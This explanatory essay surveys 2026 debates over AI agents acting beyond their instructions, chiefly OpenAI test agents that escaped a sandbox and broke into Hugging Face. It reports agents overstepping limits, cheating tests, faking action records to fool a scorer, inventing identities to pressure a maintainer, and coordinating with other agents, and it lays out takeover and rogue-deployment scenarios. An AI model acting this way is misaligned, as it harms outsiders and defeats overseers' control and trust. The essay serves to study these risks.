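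That claim is plausible for the July announcement. It fits OpenAI's later technical report less well, because that report disclosed many of the missed warnings that critics now use against the company. The publicity also brought inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, which a company seeking good publicity would want to avoid. OpenAI could benefit from saying that its agents improvised the attack, but that doesn't make the account false.

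### AI as normal technology

The broadest theory behind the tool view predates these incidents. It comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeats that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. The two are expanding the idea into a book planned for 2027.

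The phrase is meant as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind is inaccurate. The prediction is that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations change slowly. The prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it, which on this view requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

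Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control starts from the common fear that as AI becomes more capable, it will gain power and people will lose control of it. Those who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning them with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but think people can withhold power from these systems.

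Narayanan and Kapoor would do this largely with methods from existing fields. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, auditors check it before and during use, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every step, because that person would soon start approving steps without checking them.

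They expect market forces to encourage much of this, with regulation filling the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

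"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. It argues that drastic measures to prevent it, such as limiting who can have powerful AI, would concentrate power and could make the world more dangerous if AI is a normal technology.

The incidents of 2026 exposed a weakness in this argument. In the argument, the paperclip robot fails harmlessly in early tests, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models harmed outsiders during testing. The 2025 essay also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective for a long time would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings, but OpenAI's persistent research model was effective enough to help break into another company.

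Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity.

They still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they no longer present control as mostly a matter of applying what engineers already know. They call for research on controlling more capable agents, tools that make existing techniques easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

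Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, which gave society time to react. The known cases fit this hypothesis, but an agent that hid its tracks well would be missing from the record, so we can't tell from these cases how often that happens. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, provided companies and governments make the right investments. This condition demands more than the ordinary precautions Khlaaf had in mind, because people would have to keep inventing new ones as agents improve.

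## The view that agents now act in ways nobody chose

Most people who hold the emergent-autonomy view agree that OpenAI was careless. They think this explains how the agents got onto the internet but not what they did there, since nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or considered breaking into it. "The AI itself was the attacker," wrote Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, in a post that the news site Common Dreams quotes.

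People who hold this view often treat three claims as one. They say that agents already take harmful actions no person approved, that this will get worse as agents become more capable, and that it could end with people permanently losing control of AI. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

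### How an assigned goal leads to unassigned means

The explanation starts with training, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task without specifying how. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) describes these systems as "grown" through something like trial and error and says researchers don't understand how they work. David Krueger is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

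A more capable model can find more ways to succeed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had stopped when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox, while the newer ones kept trying until they found a way through. OpenAI had also trained the main model in the July attack to be persistent, so greater capability may not fully explain the difference.

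Some of these routes break rules that people assumed but never enforced. OpenAI presumably saw no need to tell a model to leave other companies alone during a test. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless developers explicitly train them not to.

Agents may break a rule even when it is written down. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an internal OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could submit something publicly on GitHub.

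The last step in the explanation is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same few things, such as access, resources and freedom from interruption, because these help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. Dillingham, in *Control Failure*, applies it to the July breach, arguing that a system with nearly any purpose tends to seek more capability, more access and fewer restrictions.

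In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the model then tried to get money to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free email provider instead. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money, and an agent with a different task could easily have tried to get money too.

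A simple formula shows when this pull should be strong. Suppose an agent could stick to permitted means or first get some extra access. The benefit of getting the access is

benefit = (p₁ − p₀) × V − q × C

where p₀ is the chance of success by permitted means, p₁ is the chance with the extra access, V is the value of success, q is the chance of a penalty and C is the size of the penalty. On an easy task p₀ is already close to 1, so there is little to gain. On an impossible task p₀ is zero, and if the agent expects no penalty, even a small p₁ makes the access worth having. Agents don't need to do this sum, because training tends to favor habits that would come out ahead in it.

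The July breach fits this pattern fairly well. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The idea that agents value freedom from interruption fits the evidence less well. If they did, we might expect each agent to protect its own run. The agents on the message board did build tools to track occasional resets of their computing environments. But some tried to trigger a reset to wipe out evidence of cheating. Others volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks, and several of these ended their runs early. The board had so many agents that losing one did the group very little harm, so the theory might still apply to the group. We would then need to explain why an agent would care about the group when training rewarded it for its own task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had a general inclination to help their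 "peers", but did not investigate how training produced it.

This cooperation most alarmed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, writes that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", because AI systems may be faster than people and better at coordinating. However, the agents sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflicts, and the investigators could not tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them.

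### What "rogue" means to the people who use it

*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls the Hugging Face breach an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". It uses the term because the agents got onto the internet and into another company's network without any human knowing or approving. Under this definition, a system can go rogue without malice or a new goal, and Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the models had not chosen their own goals.

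OpenAI's staff knew from earlier runs that agents could get around their limits, but they did not know about this attack.

The foundation also concedes that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could have stopped the agents by switching those computers off. That would not work against an agent that had copied its weights to a computer elsewhere. Even so, OpenAI could not make use of this control for about a week after the attack, because it did not know there was anything to stop.

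Dillingham, a research fellow at the same foundation, wrote soon after OpenAI's first announcement and accepted its early explanation that the agents were seeking the test's answers. The later correction doesn't affect his main point, which is that denying the model internet access was OpenAI's simplest safeguard, and it failed against a model that nobody had told to escape. He writes that the models "were not trying to escape", but his subtitle is about governing AI that wants to. Neither phrase quite fits the system he describes, which escaped because escaping was useful for its task.

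Samuel Hammond, another member of the foundation, seems to want a stricter use of the word "rogue". He distinguishes AI that misbehaves from true "rogue AI", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander defends calling the agents rogue. Alexander asks whether the system would have resisted being turned off. The investigators' account does not settle this, since they did not examine how the agents would have behaved in more serious situations.

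### A scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had published a scale for judging such events before they happened. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They borrow the method intelligence agencies use to watch for early signs of an attack.

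They list seven signs. Four are deception, manipulation, self-preserving behavior and acquiring resources without authorization. The other three are scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate; goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong for a new situation; and drift, a gradual loss of good behavior. Their warning levels depend on where and how often these signs appear.

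| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Normal operation, with none of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
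| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI at level 2, because the agents had affected real systems and not just test ones, and because all the cases showed the same sign, unauthorized resource acquisition. It found that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, or to appear to have completed them, and were not pursuing any broader goal.

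Level 2 looks low given the scale's wording. The institute found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the AISI case, where an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Three signs in a single case is one of the features of level 4. The institute may have meant that level 4 requires all of its features, including widespread incidents, but the wording is unclear.

The rating also came before some important evidence. Three weeks later, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7% of the agent records they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes were small experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but similar techniques could also mislead a human reviewer.

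*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases differently, by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). By these measures the July breach was fairly mild, because Hugging Face cut the agents off within days and the known damage was limited. The two approaches can give different results because the institute counts warning signs, which can accumulate well before anyone is badly hurt.

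### Whether more capable agents will do this more

The belief that things will get worse rests partly on the idea that more capable agents find more routes to a goal, including forbidden ones. People can block the routes they think of, but a sufficiently capable agent will find others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

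Some direct evidence also supports this, including the earlier OpenAI models that gave up when they reached the sandbox's limits. AISI's tests of seven models come closer to a fair comparison. The only two that went out of scope, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were both very capable at hacking. But Mythos 5 did so far more often, which suggests that a model's training may matter as well as its capability.

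A growing number of incidents is weaker evidence. In March, Krueger argued that "three in three weeks is a pattern." In one, an agent deleted Summer Yue's inbox, probably in error. In another, a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and Krueger acknowledges that nobody outside knows why. In the third, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. These cases may have little in common beyond their timing. The summer's incidents support his view much better, though by then companies were also running more agents and looking harder for problems.

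In all the cases that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. People could change all three conditions. But the institute also asks, without settling the question, whether similar behavior at two leading companies means that their models have crossed a shared threshold of capability.

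Another reason to expect things to get worse is that misbehavior may become harder to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favor the tool view, say the AI safety community believes alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. The Hugging Face agents wrote down their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that even agents prone to falsifying records of their actions didn't seem inclined to falsify their reasoning. If later agents do learn to hide it, investigators will lose their best evidence of why an agent did something.

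Dillingham accepts that agents already act without approval and expects the danger to grow. He thinks better oversight and much more research could solve the problem, and in his essay he does not predict a permanent loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan, who do not go as far, call the summer's events loss-of-control incidents but remain hopeful about control.

### From a break-in to permanent loss of control

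Nate Soares takes this view furthest. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Soares calls the July attack "in a sense, GPT's first felony". He means that the agents, on their own initiative, committed crimes that would bring a person serious punishment.

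His argument that this could lead to catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence. The agents took internet access because it was useful. Later ones might take energy or computing power, or win the trust of people who then help them escape or copy themselves. He thinks AI would eventually replace humans as the smartest species on the planet. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he said.

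Soares and several colleagues had already set out the longer argument in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a year before the breach. They begin with the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. They argue that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and that with today's methods these would very likely be the wrong goals. They therefore expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

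The 2026 incidents are relevant to only part of this argument. They show that training can produce strong tendencies that developers did not want, and that an agent may act on them even when it recognizes that the action is not allowed. They don't show that AI will become vastly superhuman, or that developers will fail to find better methods before then. The agents also mostly kept the goal they were given but pursued it by terrible means, whereas *The Problem* is about systems with the wrong goals.

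*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that chose leaders, gathered resources and systematically investigated "their own mortality". The institute describes some of the same behavior much more plainly, as that of agents focused on the task at hand.

People who fear permanent loss of control also disagree about whether the problem has a technical solution. Soares thinks alignment is an engineering challenge that people can solve with enough time. Krueger doesn't expect any amount of investment to solve it in the foreseeable future. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make no forecast, but argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make the problem a national security priority.

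Ajeya Cotra's estimate has probably drawn the most attention, partly because she helped investigate the breach. She works at METR on how people might lose control of advanced AI. In her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which Clark quotes, she writes that the incident feels like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far agents have moved towards a takeover, not how likely one is. Her starting point was the cheating that researchers knew about six months before the breach, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own work passed.

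She measures that distance by how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. These mostly describe what agents are inclined to do, and she gives no calculation for the figure. She had expected a handful of separate escapes and occasional notes between agents, so the estimate partly reflects how wrong she had been.

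Cotra thinks one more jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they might gain control over how the company built future systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems, which would give the agents a way to seize power by force.

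Each step makes the next easier, but people would have to keep handing over work for a long time without noticing the problem. The July agents hid their activity from an imagined scorer but made little effort to hide it from people, though Cotra thinks they easily could have tried. For that reason, she says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode that the breach may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

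METR examined leading companies' internal models in February and March 2026 and concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not avoid detection indefinitely. In late August, Cotra wrote that the best agents would probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment by the end of February 2027. She was predicting what agents would be able to do, and a takeover would require much more.

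## Where the two views part, and the case that intention does not matter

Both sides mostly agree on what happened in July. They disagree about who chose the attack, what the failed safeguards prove, whether we can learn anything about everyday agents from such tests, and what the word "rogue" means. Some researchers think we can skip much of this argument, because an agent can do serious damage whether or not it intends anything.

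### Who chose the attack?

Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, takes the tool view in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He says that models don't have intent, but that humans do and train models with goals in mind. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a post in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and compares agents to water finding its way down a slope.

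OpenAI's review of its own training supports part of this. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to behave similarly in the July test. If so, the habit came from a process that people designed, although they did not mean to reward cheating.

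But a habit of looking for loopholes doesn't determine which target an agent chooses. OpenAI had also given the agents more than a goal. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) explains that ExploitGym's tasks usually suggest a weakness to exploit. The agents therefore had an approved approach and abandoned it, often because it didn't work.

Some of them then took directions from other agents. OpenAI describes one that paused its plan to run code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first one treated this as authorization and carried on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they picked at random had at some point received work that traced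 back to it. People set the original goal for all of these agents, but other agents set some of the later ones.

Whether this makes the attack the agents' own action depends on what counts as an action. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that philosophers usually explain actions by the actor's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. By that standard, the attack may have been nobody's action, because the agents may have no mind and the people did not plan it. Under a weaker standard, all that matters is where the choice between possible steps was made. In July it was made in the agents' runs, while no one at OpenAI was aware of it.

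The emergent-autonomy view requires only the weaker standard, which doesn't excuse OpenAI. Platformer argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even without fully controlling them.

The prompt that OpenAI gave the agents could change some minds. If OpenAI told them to get the flag by any means, the attack would look much more like something it had asked for. It would be hard to maintain that people had chosen the means, even indirectly, if the prompt included an instruction to stay inside the sandbox. One agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions were to exploit the assigned target and not Hugging Face. That is a hint about what the prompt said, but it is only the agent's reading, and OpenAI has not published the prompt.

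### What do the failed safeguards prove?

Better safeguards would very probably have stopped the breach. People who hold the tool view, including Khlaaf, conclude that negligence caused it. They can point to the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Nguyen and colleagues also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Klonick quotes Jake Williams of IANS Research, who said that a story about a model escaping its sandbox can also be read as an admission of having built the sandbox wrong.

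Joshua Saxe, by contrast, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had done it for years. He thinks the models have now become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that containment becomes harder to guarantee as models improve at the skill the test measures.

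These explanations are compatible. A break-in needs a gap and an agent able to use it, so removing either one would have prevented the attack. Earlier OpenAI models had stopped at the same obstacle, which suggests that growing capability was a cause even if better safeguards would have worked. Growing capability doesn't excuse the company, though. Unknown flaws might explain the first escapes in May, but by July staff had seen agents get online and take over the package service.

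OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI also trained the model, so this conclusion does not shift blame away from the company, though it may sound that way. If capability is rising, the standard of reasonable care rises with it, and a company that keeps its old habits can become negligent.

A fairly simple experiment would help separate the causes. Researchers could put older and newer models into the same sandbox, with the same gaps, and count how many get out. They could then close the known gaps, turn on the monitors, have staff respond to every alert, and count again. If the newest models still got out, negligence would no longer be enough to explain it. If escapes stopped and stayed rare as models improved, people who fear growing autonomy should worry less. OpenAI's new monitoring rules will produce some evidence of this kind, though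 outsiders will mostly depend on what the company discloses.

### Do tests without safeguards tell us about ordinary use?

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, pointed out to Live Science that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its normal controls to see what the models could do. The test also rewarded hacking, and many of its tasks may have been impossible. Few people ask an agent to do anything like this. OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which seems to confirm that the July result is weak evidence of how a customer's agent would behave.

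A hundredfold cut can still leave many attacks, however. If agents without the set-up attacked infrastructure in one run out of ten, the cut would bring this down to one in 1,000, or about 100 attacks in 100,000 runs. The one-in-ten rate and the number of runs are invented, and the real rate on everyday tasks could be far lower, because most tasks give an agent no reason to attack anything. OpenAI measured the drop only on ExploitGym, so nobody can work out the everyday rate from it.

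Testing and real use also overlap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect AI companies to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, which will often be more capable than the public versions and may have fewer safeguards. An accident inside one of these companies can affect people outside it before the public has access to the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

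Other cases began with harmless requests. The gym member's agent ran on a public model, and nobody had switched off its safeguards. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was doing health research. These cases show that an agent can overstep without being asked to hack, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

Both sides could learn most from a count of how often agents take unwanted actions in ordinary use. A company would take a large random sample of customers' sessions, with the usual safeguards on, and let outsiders check how many included an action that the customer had not approved and would have refused. It would repeat this with each new model. If the rate stayed close to zero, the alarming tests would look like poor guides to everyday use. If it rose from one model to the next while the safeguards stayed the same, the tests would look more like early warnings.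 Anthropic's wider search of its own transcripts is a move in this direction.

### Does "rogue" require an intention?

The Live Science article appeared on 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted its role. Buckley told the magazine that the models had not developed an agenda of their own or attacked Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". He compared them to a dog sent to fetch a ball by someone who has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there. In his view, people would say they had underestimated how literally the dog would take the task, rather than call it rogue.

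Alan Woodward had said much the same to Scientific American. He denied that the agent was running amok or had gone rogue, and said that its way out "was to cheat, basically". Cheating requires breaking a rule, so he may have conceded more than he intended. He also criticized OpenAI, calling it "slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Live Science six days later in *Going rogue*. He disputes almost none of the facts in the article and agrees that the model kept the objective OpenAI had given it, but he calls the "didn't go rogue" framing "deeply misleading". He cites a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips pursues that goal so relentlessly and competently that it causes a catastrophe, without ever departing from its instructions. By Buckley's standard, that AI would not be rogue either.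 People hear "it didn't go rogue" as "there is no need to worry", and Häggström argues that the phrase can't mean this if it also applies to an AI that ends the world.

The argument refutes the idea that an agent is safe as long as it keeps its assigned goal. It is weaker support for the claim that the July attack was a step towards catastrophe, because the paperclip AI is vastly more capable than anything that attacked Hugging Face. It is also a better objection to the article's headline than to Buckley's own view, since he did not tell anyone to relax. He said that security professionals should take the models' abilities seriously and that more capable systems will exploit opportunities people fail to anticipate, and Häggström would presumably agree with both statements.

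Seth and Marcus have a different worry about language. They were responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents on OpenAI's message boards as a series of secret "civilizations" that were wiped out and re-emerged. Seth argues that such descriptions distract people from the lax sandboxing, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. He objects even to saying that agents assume or want things.

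His complaint about "civilizations" is reasonable, but banning all such words would make the attack harder to explain. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of what they wrongly believed about the scorer. "Believed" is useful shorthand for whatever in the system produced that behavior, and it doesn't imply that the agents were conscious.

Someone who reserves "rogue" for an agent with its own agenda should change their mind if an agent keeps collecting access after its task is finished and the access can no longer help. A few of the July agents came close. One wrote that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. People who share Häggström's fear should be reassured if capable agents reliably stop when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and stop safely, so evidence on this may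 arrive fairly soon.

No evidence will persuade everyone. Häggström criticized a Swedish robotics professor for suggesting that the breach might have been a publicity stunt, and then heard from people who defended the idea. He worries that some of them are so sure agents can't act outside their users' intentions that they dismiss any example as a lie.

### Dangerous without intending anything

Making intention the test creates practical problems. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois soon after the breach. When an incident has not caused serious harm, these laws require a report only if, among other conditions, the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Arnold and Llerena doubted that OpenAI had to report the breach, partly because deception is hard to define when it depends on what an agent intended. An investigator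 might need months to determine the agent's intention, but it was obvious within days that an agent had entered another company's servers.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a longtime critic of language models, thinks agents are dangerous partly because they understand so little. In an interview by Brangham and Norris for PBS NewsHour on 31 August 2026, he said that agents have become more powerful because developers added loops that make them keep trying until they succeed. But he considers them "fundamentally not actually that smart". He argues that an agent told not to harm people or steal credentials will not really grasp what you mean, and that running more agents at once increases the risk.

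Marcus was most alarmed by how little monitoring there was. An agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and he thought a monitoring system should have flagged a sentence like that for someone to check. He agreed that people should avoid treating agents as human, but admitted that everyday language has few alternatives.

Marcus's claim about weak comprehension is the most doubtful part of his argument. The agents described the rule they were breaking quite accurately, and a few refused to join in because of it. They also found new flaws in Hugging Face's software, which takes considerable skill. Marcus could answer that writing a correct sentence about a rule is different from understanding why it matters. His practical conclusion holds either way, because telling agents the rules won't be enough whether they fail to understand them or understand them and break them anyway.

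An agent that reliably obeyed plain prohibitions, even on impossible tasks and under pressure from other agents, would be good evidence against his view. It would also count against the view that agents will use forbidden means more often as they become more capable.

### Risk and the control people give up

Mitchell and three colleagues had made a more general argument in early 2025, when all four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They argue that the more control a user gives an agent, the more risks to people arise, and they sort systems into five levels according to who controls what.

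| Level | What the model does | Who is in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect how the program runs | People |
| Router | Chooses between paths that people have written | People decide how each step works; the system decides when it happens |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to enter into it | People decide what gets done; the system decides how |
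| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | People decide which tools exist; the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | The system |

To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change as the system gained control. For some values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent with more freedom can be more helpful and save more time, but it can also replace workers and make mistakes that take longer to fix. They found that risks to privacy, security and safety increase with autonomy.

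They give two main reasons why safety gets worse, and neither requires the agent to want anything. First, people write safeguards for the situations they foresee, but a more autonomous agent can create more and more processes that those safeguards don't cover. Second, steps that each seem safe can combine into something harmful.

Their historical example involves no agent. In 1980, American computer systems wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the false alarm only by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, even if the AI is as capable as a human. They prefer systems that leave people some control, along with reliable ways to override an agent and to verify that it stays within its limits.

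The argument is based on reasoning and examples, so it can't show how quickly risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next. Mitchell and colleagues also give rather little weight to the benefits of full autonomy. They find no clear ones, though many people use agents because they can leave them running unattended for hours.

The July breach also shows that a developer can build an agent for one level of autonomy and end up running it at another. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. OpenAI had set constraints, and by this definition its agents became fully autonomous when they got around them. Mitchell and colleagues also call for better ways to verify an agent's limits, which may matter more than a rule against designing fully autonomous agents.

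We could test the main claim, that control is the important variable, by comparing agents with narrow and broad permissions on similar tasks. If both groups harmed outsiders equally often, the claim would be wrong. People who hold the tool view would also have to reconsider, because narrowing permissions is one of their main remedies.

### What six agents did in two weeks

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the best evidence of unexpected behavior without any claim about intention. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands without restriction. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. *Agents of Chaos* uses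 "believed" and "refused" to describe only an agent's observable behavior and what it reported.

They describe eleven cases of failure. In one, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash wiped its owner's local email set-up and announced that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

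A person had approved the reset, so this was not purely autonomous harm. But that person had no authority over the account, and the owner didn't know about the reset. Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't answer, who was at fault: the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model.

Some of the other failures also began with a researcher trying to cause trouble. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then revealed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it. This is closer to misuse, although it also shows how easily an agent can fail to apply its reason for refusing to a different request for the same information.

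The more ordinary failures are better examples of harm nobody wanted. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Ash was asked to monitor a file, started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete. It could list the problems this would cause on a larger scale, but left both programs running. Another agent, Flux, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two.

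All of these are errors by agents that had far more power than they could handle, which is close to what Marcus describes. Shapira and colleagues make the same point using a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Their agents could install software and rewrite their own instructions, which fits level 4. But the agents understood their situation only at level 2, because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person.

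Other results suggest that agents do not readily act on their own. People started most of what the agents did. Even when their owners told them to work independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. They also resisted some attacks. One agent refused more than 14 versions of a trick involving false claims of authority, and another would not forge an email's sender however the researcher framed the request.

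The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that these vulnerabilities exist, and one clear example is enough for that. They expect better engineering to fix some of them. Others may be harder to remove, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

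Repeating the study with newer models, the recommended settings and ordinary users would show how many of the failures came from the set-up. If most of them disappeared, the tool view would gain support. It would be harder to blame configuration if agents still made serious mistakes in well-run systems without anyone pushing them.

Even if we set intention aside, some models can be more dangerous than others. Every model in AISI's tests had internet access, but Mythos 5 took nearly all of the out-of-scope actions. Developers can measure such tendencies by observing a model across many runs, without first deciding whether it intends what it does.

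## What the public believes about agents acting on their own

Most Americans worry that AI could harm people without anyone telling it to. When pollsters make them choose, though, more fear what other people will do with AI than what AI will do on its own. Both findings come from national polls in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. These polls mostly concern future AI or harm on a huge scale, so they don't show whether people think today's agents could cause smaller harms, such as taking away a stranger's place at the gym.

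### A choice between two fears

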